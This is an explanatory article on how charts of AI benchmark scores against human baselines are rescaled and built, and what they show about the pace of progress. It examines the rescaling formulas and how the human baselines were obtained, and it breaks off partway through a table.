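# Charts of AI benchmark scores against a human baseline: how they are built and what they show about the pace of progress

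## The charts and the claims made from them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be labelling photographs, answering questions about a passage of text or fixing bugs in a computer program, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score credited to people on the same tasks. Those people may be specialists with doctorates, paid online workers or a single student.

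Since 2021 one type of chart has used human baselines to show many benchmarks together. The chart maker rescales every benchmark so that its human baseline falls at the same height, the human line, and then draws a curve for each benchmark through the best AI scores over time. The curves for old benchmarks rise to the line slowly, and those for new ones rise quickly. Journalists, forecasters and international reports on AI safety have reprinted such charts as evidence of rapid progress, and often of accelerating progress. It is hard to tell from the chart alone how much of the acceleration comes from the AI systems and how much from the tests, the human baselines and the choice of what to plot.

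*Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), an interactive chart from the statistics website Our World in Data, is a typical example. The horizontal axis runs from 1998 to 2023. On the vertical axis, zero is human performance and −100 is the score of the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. All twelve curves start at −100. The curve for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starts at the far left and takes more than a decade to reach zero. Towards the right edge, the curves for language benchmarks from 2018 onwards are much steeper. This gives even readers who don't know the tests the impression that progress sped up.

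"Saturation" has two meanings in discussions of these charts. Many chart makers use it to mean that a system has reached the human line. In the stricter sense, a benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The human line can be well below that ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts score about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A system that also scores 70% has reached the human line but could still improve by 30 percentage points.

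### From Dynabench to Our World in Data

The original chart is the first figure of *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how to build better tests. It plots six benchmarks: MNIST, Switchboard (transcribing conversational speech), ImageNet (naming the objects in photographs), two versions of SQuAD (answering questions about a passage, with unanswerable questions mixed into the second version) and GLUE (a suite of language-understanding tasks). Kiela and colleagues set the starting score at −1 and the human baseline at zero. They wrote in their opening sentence that machine-learning models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance but routinely do so within a few years on newer datasets, and people have read the chart this way ever since.

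They attributed this to real technical progress, in computing power and algorithms, and equally to the rise of benchmarks, which gave researchers a common target. Even the people who built a test could badly misjudge it, as happened with GLUE. At its release in 2018, its creators described solving it as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Systems matched the human baseline within a year, and by 2021 they also topped the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, the harder suite meant to replace it.

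Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to criticize how models are tested. They wrote that a reader of the figure might understandably think the field had built models with human-like command of language, but that practitioners know it has not. Systems that scored above the human line still failed on simple examples, partly because the benchmarks contained accidental patterns that made them easier than they looked. Their remedy was Dynabench, a web platform where people write examples meant to fool a current model, other people check that the examples are fair, and the results become the next round of the test. Because people keep rewriting the test against the best available model, it might stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark.

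Kiela and colleagues had substantial evidence for the gap. On natural language inference, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, models that scored above 90% on the two standard benchmarks could not pass 50% on the later rounds of examples written to fool them. Across the platform's first four tasks, the models got between 33% and 44% of the collected examples wrong, after human checking. These error rates are close to a worst case because the writers were looking for weaknesses, and Kiela and colleagues said the worst case interested them more than the average. The rates don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary text, but they do show that a model could score above the human baseline and still have large weaknesses that were easy to find.

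Two years later, Kiela and three co-authors called the figure "hopelessly outdated" and redrew it in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the website of Contextual AI, which sells language-model products to businesses. They concentrated on language benchmarks, adding SuperGLUE, HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a scene) and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of reasoning tasks on which earlier models did poorly), among others. They laid the new curves over the old ones and concluded that the time it took to solve a benchmark after its introduction still looked very different from before the recent boom.

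According to that post, the newest curves were slightly less steep than the ones just before them. After models quickly reached the human baseline on GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers had built much harder benchmarks. They had also begun to test models with few or no worked examples, which is harder than letting a model train on the task first. The best-known chart of this kind therefore shows much faster progress on the modern benchmarks than on the old ones, followed by a slight slowdown, rather than a steady acceleration from each generation of tests to the next. When the post was written, models were still well short of the human baseline on BIG-Bench Hard.

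TIME magazine published a version of the chart the same year under a bolder title, which stated that AI had surpassed people at a number of tasks and that the rate at which it surpasses them at new tasks is increasing. The chart appeared in Henshall (2023), *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. Henshall used benchmarks to show the progress so far, but he explained that progress, and forecast more of it, from trends in inputs. Developers were spending more on computing power, training their systems on more data and finding algorithms that did more with both, and the experts he interviewed expected this to continue for at least a few years.

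Our World in Data took its numbers from the 2023 post, multiplied the scale by a hundred and labelled the curves with abilities instead of benchmark names. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, became "General knowledge tests", HellaSwag became "Predictive reasoning" and SuperGLUE became "Nuanced language interpretation". The page explains which benchmark each label refers to, but someone who meets the chart in a slide deck sees a curve for "Complex reasoning", rather than for a particular set of puzzles, approach or cross human performance.

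The chart's data also stop in 2023. A copy of the page from November 2026 lists the last update as April 2024 and the next as due in December 2026. A chart downloaded in 2026 therefore leaves out nearly three years of AI systems.

### Stanford's yearly figure

A second family of charts comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). These charts give the best system's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 100% equals the human score and 105% is 5% above it. They don't use a starting score, so curves can begin at any height, and a benchmark on which systems were already good at the outset starts high.

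The 2025 edition had eight curves, covering ImageNet, questions about images, two language benchmarks, MMLU, competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond and MMMU (college-level questions that combine text with pictures). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, has eleven. The additions are AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and two benchmarks for systems that act on their own: OSWorld, where the system operates a computer, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes bugs in real software. Both of the latter were still slightly below the human baseline at the end of 2025. On OSWorld the best system completed 66.3% of tasks against a human baseline of about 72%, or roughly 92% on the chart's scale.

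The authors based the chapter's leading claim, that AI capability "is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it", on this and other evidence. They wrote that tests intended to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Their main exhibit was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions built to be difficult for AI, on which the best systems gained 30 percentage points in one year. Such a large gain on such a test is the best kind of support the claim could have, but it isn't an example of saturation, and Humanity's Last Exam is not among the eleven curves. Later in the chapter, the authors gave a longer estimate, writing that harder tests often stay useful "for only a few years".

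They also wrote that the pace of improvement on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified "is rapidly accelerating", and cited a rise on SWE-bench Verified from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Showing acceleration requires at least three yearly values, because two give only a single rate of improvement, and neither benchmark existed before 2024.

In the chapter, Stanford HAI also warns that the chart covers only tasks suited to structured scoring, that developers sometimes report better results than independent testers get, and that one review found that the share of invalid questions in widely used benchmarks ranged from 2% to 42%. Other people who reprint the figure include few of these warnings.

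### What others have drawn from the charts

The 2024 edition of the AI Index led to the most quoted headline of this kind, "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", which the journal *Nature* ran with a graph of the familiar type. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at the ability itself. A system may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. It may have found a shortcut, like the image classifier that identified malignant skin cancers partly by noticing a ruler in the photograph. Even a high score achieved without either may not predict a system's real-world performance as it would a person's. Mitchell accepted that progress had been astounding, but objected to naming benchmarks after the abilities their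 creators hoped to measure. Her objection applies fully to Our World in Data's relabelled curves, and a little less to Stanford's, because the legend prints each benchmark's name beside the ability.

Writers easily move from reporting test scores to making claims about abilities. *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, posted on the data graphics site Voronoi, redrew the 2025 figure and concluded that AI had passed people "in almost every technical task". The chart showed systems above the human line on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, MMMU, OpenAI's o1 model scored 78.2% against a human 82.6%.

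Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious claim from the Our World in Data chart in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that it used to take decades to crack a widely used benchmark but "now it feels like mere months", and that the field was "literally running out of benchmarks". His own examples took about three years, which is still remarkably quick for tests that their makers had hoped would last. MMLU appeared in 2020, and scores were near 90% about three years later. MATH, a set of competition problems, appeared in 2021, when the best models scored about 5%. Scores reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and passed 90% around the time of the essay.

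Aschenbrenner's more persuasive evidence is that models improved faster than expected. The paper that introduced MATH suggested that achieving strong results just by enlarging models would be impractical, and that new algorithms would probably be needed. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted ranges for MATH scores the following June, and the actual result was far above the upper end of those ranges. Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would reach expert level on GPQA within a generation or two, and this prediction held up well. The *International AI Safety Report* records scores of 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023, slightly above random guessing, 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for o1-preview that September. The report also puts human experts at 70%, so by that baseline o1-preview had matched them, but Aschenbrenner had put experts at about 80%.

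Yet acceleration plays almost no part in Aschenbrenner's central argument. He expected dramatic results by 2027 because computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by a roughly constant factor every year, and he thought they would keep doing so. He asked readers to believe "in straight lines on a graph". The benchmark chart adds urgency, but the forecast does not depend on it.

Two editions of an international scientific assessment of AI safety printed their own versions of the Dynabench figure. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) added MMLU, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench to the older series and placed the chart under a heading saying that general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly". The text just below cautioned that benchmarks are highly limited compared with real-world tasks, that some models had accidentally been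 trained on the solutions, and that people and AI systems have such different strengths that comparing them often means little. The full report of January 2025 kept a chart of the same type, with data to 2024, but did not extrapolate from it. It said the available evidence was consistent with slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances in capabilities in the coming years. It also attributed part of the jump on GPQA to o1-preview's method of writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation on each question.

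The charts continued to circulate in 2026, mostly as accepted background. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, a February paper on how consistently models perform, reprints the Safety Report's figure with a caption about models going quickly from poor performance to surpassing human experts. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an interactive website, plots Stanford's 2026 data for four benchmarks of autonomous systems, on which the best scores rose from between 1% and 20% in 2024 to between 66% and 93%. Dashed lines mark human performance, and the text describes the systems as "closing in" on it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific research, states the inference most plainly, calling the succession of ever harder benchmarks itself "an indirect indicator of accelerating AI capabilities".

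### Three claims in one picture

Like most readings of the charts, that last sentence goes from the claim that AI systems beat people on these tests to the claim that they beat people sooner on newer tests, and then to the claim that AI ability is accelerating. Either of the first two claims could be true while the next is false.

Of the claims made from these charts, the best supported is that AI systems beat people on these tests. When a curve crosses the human line, some system has scored higher than the human baseline. The dispute is about what that score means, which depends on who the people were, how hard they tried, and whether a system with that score can do the task the benchmark is named after.

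The claim that systems beat newer tests sooner is based on the time from a benchmark's publication to the date when the best system equals the human baseline. The choice of benchmarks matters more than the individual scores, because a different list could give a different trend. The original figure used six popular benchmarks from three fields. Systems took longest to equal the human baseline in handwriting and speech and did so fastest in language, so some of the difference may be due to the field as much as the decade.

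The curves on the chart don't measure whether AI systems are improving faster, because the chart draws the starting gap between systems and people at the same height for every test. Suppose ability rises by a constant ten units a year. If researchers publish a test in 2000 on which people are 100 units ahead of the best system, systems catch up in 2010. If they publish another in 2018 on which people are only 20 units ahead, systems catch up in 2020. The newer curve climbs five times as steeply, although ability grew at the same rate throughout. But if people had been 100 units ahead on the newer test too, catching up in two years would mean that ability was growing by fifty units a year, and the steeper curve would reflect a real acceleration.

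People who read acceleration into the charts have a reasonable case that the second situation is nearer the truth. Test makers have been trying to widen the gap between the best system and the human baseline. They moved from handwritten digits to doctoral-level science and wrote questions specifically to defeat current models, yet systems kept mastering the tests sooner than expected. That record shows that specialists underestimated the pace of progress. It can't show whether the pace was rising, because people who expect slow progress will be surprised by fast progress even when it is steady. The newer tests are also harder mostly in the sense that people find them harder. That doesn't establish how far the best system was below the human baseline when each test came out, measured in units comparable across tests, and the rescaling removes that information from the charts.

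## How scores are rescaled to a human line

To plot scores from speech transcription, image recognition and exam benchmarks on one axis, a chart maker has to convert them to a shared scale. The conversion is one line of arithmetic, but it determines how steep each curve looks and how far it can rise above the human line.

### The formulas

Let X be a system's score on a benchmark, H the human baseline and S the starting score, all as percentages of tasks done correctly. Contextual AI rescaled each result with this formula:

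(X − H) / |S − H|

The vertical bars stand for the size of the difference without its sign. Between the starting score at −1 and the human baseline at 0, the number gives the share of the original gap that remains, so −0.25 means that a quarter of it is left. Our World in Data multiplied the result by 100. TIME magazine's version also moved the scale up, so that it runs from 0% at the start to 100% at the human line:

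100 × (X − S) / (H − S)

All three charts therefore show the same curves and differ only in the numbers on the vertical axis. On Our World in Data's axis, −50 means that half of the gap between AI and human scores when the benchmark came out remains. It doesn't mean that a system scores half as well as people, or 50 points below them.

The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a simpler formula without S, 100 × X / H.

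All of these formulas are meant for scores where higher is better, but speech researchers usually report error rates. Suppose people get 6% of the words in a recording wrong and the first system gets 20% wrong. Contextual AI's formula then gives (20 − 6) / 14, which is +1, and the curve falls towards zero as systems improve. Converting the errors to accuracies, 94% and 80%, only turns this curve upside down, so that it starts at −1. The conversion changes more than the direction of the AI Index curve, because the system has 85% of the human accuracy but makes more than three times as many errors.

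Scores of this kind are older than the charts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, test them on dozens of Atari video games, where a good score might be 20 in one game and 20,000 in another. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an early paper on using these games as a test, considered dividing each program's score by the score from random play. That worked badly on Freeway, where random play scores close to zero, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands. The version that caught on has two fixed points, as the charts do. With R for the score from random play, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines it as:

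(X − R) / |H − R|

The important difference from the charts is the lower point. Random play in a given game scores the same today as it did ten years ago, whereas S depends on how good AI systems were when the benchmark came out and which of them its authors tried.

### The same score on each scale

MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is a good worked example because *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports every number the formulas need. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The best-known system they tested, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, but UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. Contextual AI's rule is to start from the best system in the benchmark's own paper, so S is 48.9.

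A hypothetical system that scores 70% has closed 52% of the gap between UnifiedQA and the experts, and its score is 78% of the experts' score. By the Atari formula, with guessing as the lower point, it has come 69% of the way from guessing to the experts' score. Two real systems from DeepMind scored below 70%. Gopher scored 60% in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and Chinchilla scored 67.6% in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

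| | MMLU score | Start at −1, human at 0 | Start at 0%, human at 100% | Percentage of human score | Guessing at 0%, human at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | −1.58 | −58% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | −1.12 | −12% | 49% | 29% |
| UnifiedQA (starting score) | 48.9% | −1.00 | 0% | 54% | 37% |
| Gopher | 60.0% | −0.73 | 27% | 67% | 54% |
| Chinchilla | 67.6% | −0.54 | 46% | 75% | 66% |
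| Example system | 70.0% | −0.48 | 52% | 78% | 69% |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of S changes the result even within a single paper. With GPT-3 as the starting point, the example system would be 57% of the way to the experts instead of 52%.

In the percentage-of-human column, a program that picks answers at random scores 28%, because the questions are multiple choice. On a benchmark where the system has to write its own answers, guessing would score about zero. Two curves on the AI Index chart can therefore start at different heights because of the answer format alone.

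Readers also mistake percentages of a human score for percentages of tasks. Stanford HAI's chapter gives a figure of "close to 100%" for SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. This has to mean close to 100% of the human baseline, because the chapter's chart of raw results, with every model in the same setup, has the best one fixing 76.8% of the bugs as of February 2026. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), says that performance went "from 60% to near 100%" but leaves out the baseline, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated the figure without it. Readers of either version would reasonably conclude that AI systems now fix nearly every bug in the test.

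### How the starting gap sets the slope

On Contextual AI's scale, a gain of ten percentage points raises a curve by 10 divided by the starting gap, which is the number of points between the best system's starting score and the human score. For MMLU the gap is 41 points, so the curve rises by 0.24. (If GPT-3 were the starting system, the gap would be 46 points and the rise 0.22.) On a hypothetical benchmark where the best system started at 70% and people score 87%, the gap is 17 points and the same gain raises the curve by 0.59.

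Systems took about three years to close the gap on MMLU. If they closed the gap on the imaginary benchmark in one year, its rescaled curve would be about three times as steep. But the gains in percentage points would be much closer, at about 14 a year on MMLU and 17 a year on the imaginary benchmark.

Every finished curve climbs exactly one unit between its start and the human line, so its average slope is one divided by the number of years it took. If systems took five years to reach the human line on each of two benchmarks, the two curves have the same average slope, even if systems gained 60 points on one and 5 points on the other. A steeper average slope means only that systems reached the human line in fewer years.

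In Atari games, the gap between the random-play score and the human score can have an extreme effect on the rescaled score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the reference scores that most of the field uses. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the human tester 12.1. In Private Eye, random play scores 24.9 and the human tester 69,571.3. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, a program that scored 60 points would get about 500% in Boxing but only about 0.05% in Private Eye.

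A small gap also magnifies any mistake in H. If the human baseline is 3 points too low, a system that appears to have just reached the human line is really 3 points short of it. Its corrected score would be −0.07 on MMLU, which is hardly visible on a chart, and −0.15 on the benchmark with the 17-point gap. Choosing a different group of people can change H by far more than 3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also report 34.5% for ordinary online workers, and with that as H, both GPT-3 and UnifiedQA would have started above the human line.

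An error in H shifts the date at which systems match people more when scores are rising slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* puts experts at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by that baseline OpenAI's o1-preview matched them in September 2024. Stanford HAI puts them at 81.2%, and by that baseline OpenAI's o3 was the first to pass them, with 87.7% in late 2024. The 11-point difference therefore moved the date by only about three months. If scores had been rising by one point a year, it would have moved the date by eleven years. Dates for old benchmarks on which scores rose slowly, such as MNIST, are much more sensitive to errors in H than dates for recent ones.

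### Ceilings

A system can't get more than 100% of the questions right, so the highest value a curve can reach on Contextual AI's scale is (100 − H) / (H − S). For MMLU this is 0.25. The MMLU curve climbed a whole unit in about three years and then had room to rise only another quarter of a unit. Because of this limit, curves on these charts have to flatten soon after they cross the human line, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that AI stalls at slightly above human level.

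Atari scores have the opposite problem, since a program can score far more points than the human tester, and a few games like Boxing can then dominate an average. Some researchers deliberately cap the scores. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a capped score that counts any result above the human baseline as 1 and any result below random play as 0. This is a sensible way to assess how many games a program plays at least as well as the tester, but it can't show progress past that point.

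The AI Index formula also has a ceiling, which makes large changes near the top look small. If people get 94.9% of a test right, a system that gets 98% right is at only 103% of the human score, even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes (2% against 5.1%). On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best accuracy in 2025 was 93%, or 115% of Stanford HAI's human baseline. The best system got 7% of the questions wrong, compared with 18.8% for the experts.

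The use determines whether the gain in accuracy or the fall in errors is the better description. Accuracies of 95% and 98% are about equally good for a student who wants help with homework, but a company that runs a million transactions through a system without checking them would get 30,000 more mistakes at 95%.

### Why two fixed points don't make a common unit

A reader who judges speed from the slope of a curve has to assume that equal distances on the vertical axis mean equal amounts of improvement. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Temperature in Celsius is an example, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale shows only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner who comes second may be a tenth of a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner who comes third.

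A benchmark score is an interval scale when it counts correct answers, but it is much closer to an ordinal scale when used to measure ability, because the value of a point depends on which questions the benchmark includes. For example, suppose AI systems improve by one equal step every year. They can answer easy questions after the first year, medium ones as well after the second, and hard ones too after the third. People can answer the easy and medium questions.

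Test A has 10 easy questions, 80 medium ones and 10 hard ones. Systems score 0, 10, 90 and 100 in successive years, and the human baseline is 90. On Contextual AI's scale, these scores become −1, −0.89, 0 and 0.11. The curve seems to show a year of stagnation, then a breakthrough, then a stall.

Test B has the same systems, people and years as Test A, but its questions are split into 33 easy, 34 medium and 33 hard. The human baseline is 67, and the curve goes from −1 to −0.51, 0 and then 0.49, so progress looks almost perfectly steady.

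This also happens on real benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU. The three smaller models, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all scored within about a point of guessing. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. On two older benchmarks, HellaSwag and SuperGLUE, the same family of models started well above chance and improved more smoothly with size. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores would have concluded that the models did not improve with size until the largest one.

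An overall score can also hide a mix of gains and losses. Chinchilla beat Gopher by an average of 7.6 points across the 57 subjects in MMLU, but it did worse on four of them, including college mathematics and formal logic, and no better on two others. If MMLU had included more logic and less international law, the gap between the two models would have been smaller.

Fixing two points on each test doesn't solve this. Two fixed points make thermometers agree because ice melts and water boils at the same temperatures for every maker, at least at the same air pressure, and because the liquid expands almost evenly in between. On the charts, the lower point is the best system's score in the year of publication, and the upper point is the score of some group of people. Both points therefore represent different levels of ability on different tests, and scores between them don't rise evenly with ability.

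The two scales can disagree about which benchmark a system is closer to human performance on. Suppose the example system that scores 70% on MMLU also scores 76% on the imaginary benchmark, where the starting score was 70% and people score 87%. On Contextual AI's scale, the system is closer to people on MMLU, at −0.48 compared with −0.65 on the imaginary benchmark. On the AI Index scale, it is closer on the imaginary one, at 87% of the human score compared with 78% on MMLU. Both results are correct because the scales define "closer" differently.

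### Plotting odds

One way to deal with the ceiling is to plot odds instead of percentages. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one: 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. They have no upper limit, so they keep rising as errors become rare. If people score 94.9% and a system scores 98%, the human odds are about 19 and the system's are 49. On GPQA Diamond, the best system of 2025 has about three times the experts' odds. Because odds grow so quickly near the top, a chart would normally use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. On that axis, calculating the odds from error rates instead of accuracies only turns the curve upside down.

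For the example system on MMLU, the odds are 0.96 at the start, 2.3 at the system's score of 70% and 8.8 for the experts. The system has come 40% of the way from the start to the experts on the logarithmic axis, 18% on an axis of plain odds and 52% on an axis of percentage points. All three scales are reasonable and have the same two fixed points, and the scores alone give no basis for choosing between them.

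Odds become more useful if the chart maker also lets curves start at different heights. On MMLU, the experts' odds were 9.2 times those of the starting system, a gap of 3.2 doublings. On the imaginary benchmark, where the starting system scores 70% and people score 87%, the gap is only 1.5 doublings. If systems close the first gap in three years and the second in one, they gain about 1.1 doublings a year on MMLU and 1.5 on the other benchmark. The second curve is then 1.4 times as steep as the first, whereas Contextual AI's formula would make it three times as steep. Readers could at least see from such a chart that MMLU began much further from the human line.

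It still wouldn't give the tests a common unit. In the example with easy, medium and hard questions, one year of progress takes the systems from 10% to 90% on Test A, an 81-fold rise in the odds, and from 33% to 67% on Test B, about a fourfold rise. Most of Test A's questions are at one level of difficulty, so a small gain in ability turns many wrong answers into right ones. To correct for that, a researcher has to estimate how sharply scores on each test rise with ability, which requires scores from many systems on many tests and some strong assumptions.

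On a test of 200 questions, going from 198 right answers to 199 doubles the odds, so the top of the curve can depend on a single question. If 2% of the answers on the answer sheet are wrong, a flawless system scores 98% and its odds never exceed 49. Scores also need to be corrected for guessing first, which moves the example system from 40% to 45% of the way.

Odds have a natural meaning in games. A chess player who doubles her odds of beating every opponent has become better at chess in almost the only sense that matters, which is why chess ratings can work. Doubling the odds of a right answer on a law exam has a less obvious meaning, because people don't care about the exam questions for their own sake.

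### What survives any rescaling

None of these objections affects the date when a system reaches the human line. Every formula used in the charts gives a higher raw score a higher place on the axis, and so do odds and logarithms. If the best system on a benchmark first equals the human baseline in March 2023, it does so on every one of these scales. The curves for Test A and Test B have completely different shapes, but both reach the human line after two years.

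A defender of the charts can therefore ignore the vertical axis and use only the date each benchmark came out and the date a system first matched people on it. Years are an interval scale, so the gaps between those dates can be compared. Systems took more than a decade to reach the human line on MNIST and about a year on GLUE, whichever formula is used to rescale the scores. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the charts merely because percentages are a poor measure of ability, since the claim that systems match people sooner on newer tests doesn't depend on percentages measuring ability evenly.

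Conclusions about the speed of AI progress require comparable starting gaps between AI and human scores, and a table of dates doesn't include those gaps.

The defence also covers only curves that have reached the human line. Contextual AI observed that the newest curves were slightly less steep than the ones just before them. That observation is weaker because systems were still well below people on BIG-Bench Hard, and the steepness of an unfinished curve depends on the scale. Forecasts that extend an unfinished curve have the same weakness. A forecaster who extended the curves in a straight line after one year would correctly predict that systems would match people on Test B a year later, but would predict eight more years for Test A, when it actually takes one.

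## Where the human baselines come from

The date when AI systems match people on a benchmark depends on the human baseline but not on the chart's scale. The baselines on these charts come from very different sources. The ImageNet baseline comes from a single researcher who first practised on 500 photographs. Several of the language baselines come from online workers, some of whom earned less than four dollars an hour. The MMLU expert score doesn't come from people taking the test.

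Contextual AI explained how it rescaled its scores but not where its human figures came from. Most of those in the table below come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human figure | Who the people were | Help, time and scoring | Rival figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.9% | One researcher, 1,500 photographs | Practised on 500 photographs; five guesses each | 88.0% (second annotator) |
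| Switchboard | 5.9% of words wrong | Professional transcribers | A second person corrected each transcript | 5.1% (IBM) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3% | Online workers | About 24 seconds a question; one worker's answer marked against others' | 77.0% (original paper) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86.8% | Online workers, about five per question | About a minute a question; majority vote | – |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Online workers, five per question | 20 practice examples per task; majority vote | – |
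| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Mostly online workers | Varied by task; mostly majority vote | – |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Nobody | Estimated from exam results and educated guesses | 34.5% (online workers) |
| HumanEval | None | Nobody | – | – |
| MATH | 90% | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 20 problems in an hour, by hand | 40% (doctoral student in computer science) |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | Specialists with doctorates or studying for them | Their answers helped decide which questions to keep | About 70% (experts hired by OpenAI) |
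| MMMU | 88.6% | Best results among 90 final-year students | Textbooks but no internet | 82.6% (middle results) |
| OSWorld | 72.4% | Computer science students | Had not seen the tasks before | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people per task | Two attempts | 60% (average test-taker) |

### Who counts as human

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, asked two people to name the object in each photograph, with five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories that includes 120 breeds of dog. One had practised on 500 photographs and got 5.1% of the test photographs wrong, while the other had practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong. Both labelled 204 of the photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but five, so a person with the knowledge of both would have an error rate of about 2.4%. The charts use 5.1%, which is a reasonable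 choice, but it mostly measures how well one diligent person had learned the categories.

Microsoft and IBM measured different human error rates on the same speech recordings. In 2016, Microsoft's researchers sent the Switchboard test to a transcription service, where one person typed out each conversation and another corrected it. The transcripts had an error rate of 5.9%, and Microsoft announced that its own system had matched it. A few months later, IBM's researchers hired three transcribers, had a further person check their work, and reported the best result, 5.1%. Neither figure is wrong, and the gap is about what one would expect between the best of three careful people and the ordinary output of a busy service.

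Human baselines vary most on exam-style benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the MMLU baseline at 89.8%, using 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions and educated guesses where they had no such scores. Online workers who actually took the test scored 34.5%. On MATH, scores ranged from 40% for a computer science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics to 90% for an Olympiad medallist. The medallist was scored on 20 problems, so each mistake lowered his score by five percentage points.

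The two GPQA Diamond figures come from different procedures. GPQA had specialists write hard science questions and other specialists answer them. The Diamond set contains questions that this second group mostly got right and most non-specialists got wrong. The second group scored 81.2% on the set, but that score is inflated because their own right answers helped determine which questions were included. OpenAI later gave the finished set to new experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%. The selection of questions probably explains part of the gap.

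For MMMU, a test of college-level questions that combine text with pictures, three students in each of 30 subjects took the test. The best, middle and worst reported results were 88.6%, 82.6% and 76.2%. Stanford HAI's AI Index used the middle figure as its human baseline in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 chapter uses the best. The top system in that chapter, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 88.2%. Yet the opening takeaway of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists multimodal reasoning, its name for this kind of question, among the areas where several models "meet or exceed human baselines". On the chapter's scores, models have passed the middle human result but remain slightly below the best.

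ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, has two human baselines, 60% and 100%. The average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks. The 100% reflects how the makers built the test rather than any one person's score, because they included only tasks that at least two people had solved. That condition is easy to meet. If nine people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed more than 99% of the time. In the AI Index chapter, the best system scored 84.6% as of February 2026, far above the average test-taker and well below the 100%.

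HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, has no measured human score. OpenAI researchers wrote a reference solution to each problem and tests to check the systems' programs, but they didn't give the problems to a group of programmers. Our World in Data still plots a "Code generation" curve against human performance. If the human line represents the reference solutions, it is at 100% by construction.

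*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving every test to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, including the instructions, answer format and tools. This would make human baselines far more comparable, but it would also make many of them much lower. On the full GPQA set, skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The best systems would have outscored a representative sample of adults on MMLU or GPQA almost as soon as the test came out, or even before. That comparison would be accurate, but it wouldn't be much use to someone who wants to know whether a system can replace a chemist.

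### How far the dates move

ImageNet, Switchboard and MATH each have more than one human baseline and well-documented AI scores, so readers can work out how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Benchmark | Usual baseline | When systems reached it | Rival baseline | When systems reached it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.1% error | February 2015 | 12.0% error | Late 2013 | Over a year earlier |
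| ImageNet | 5.1% error | February 2015 | 2.4% error | Mid-2017 | About two and a half years later |
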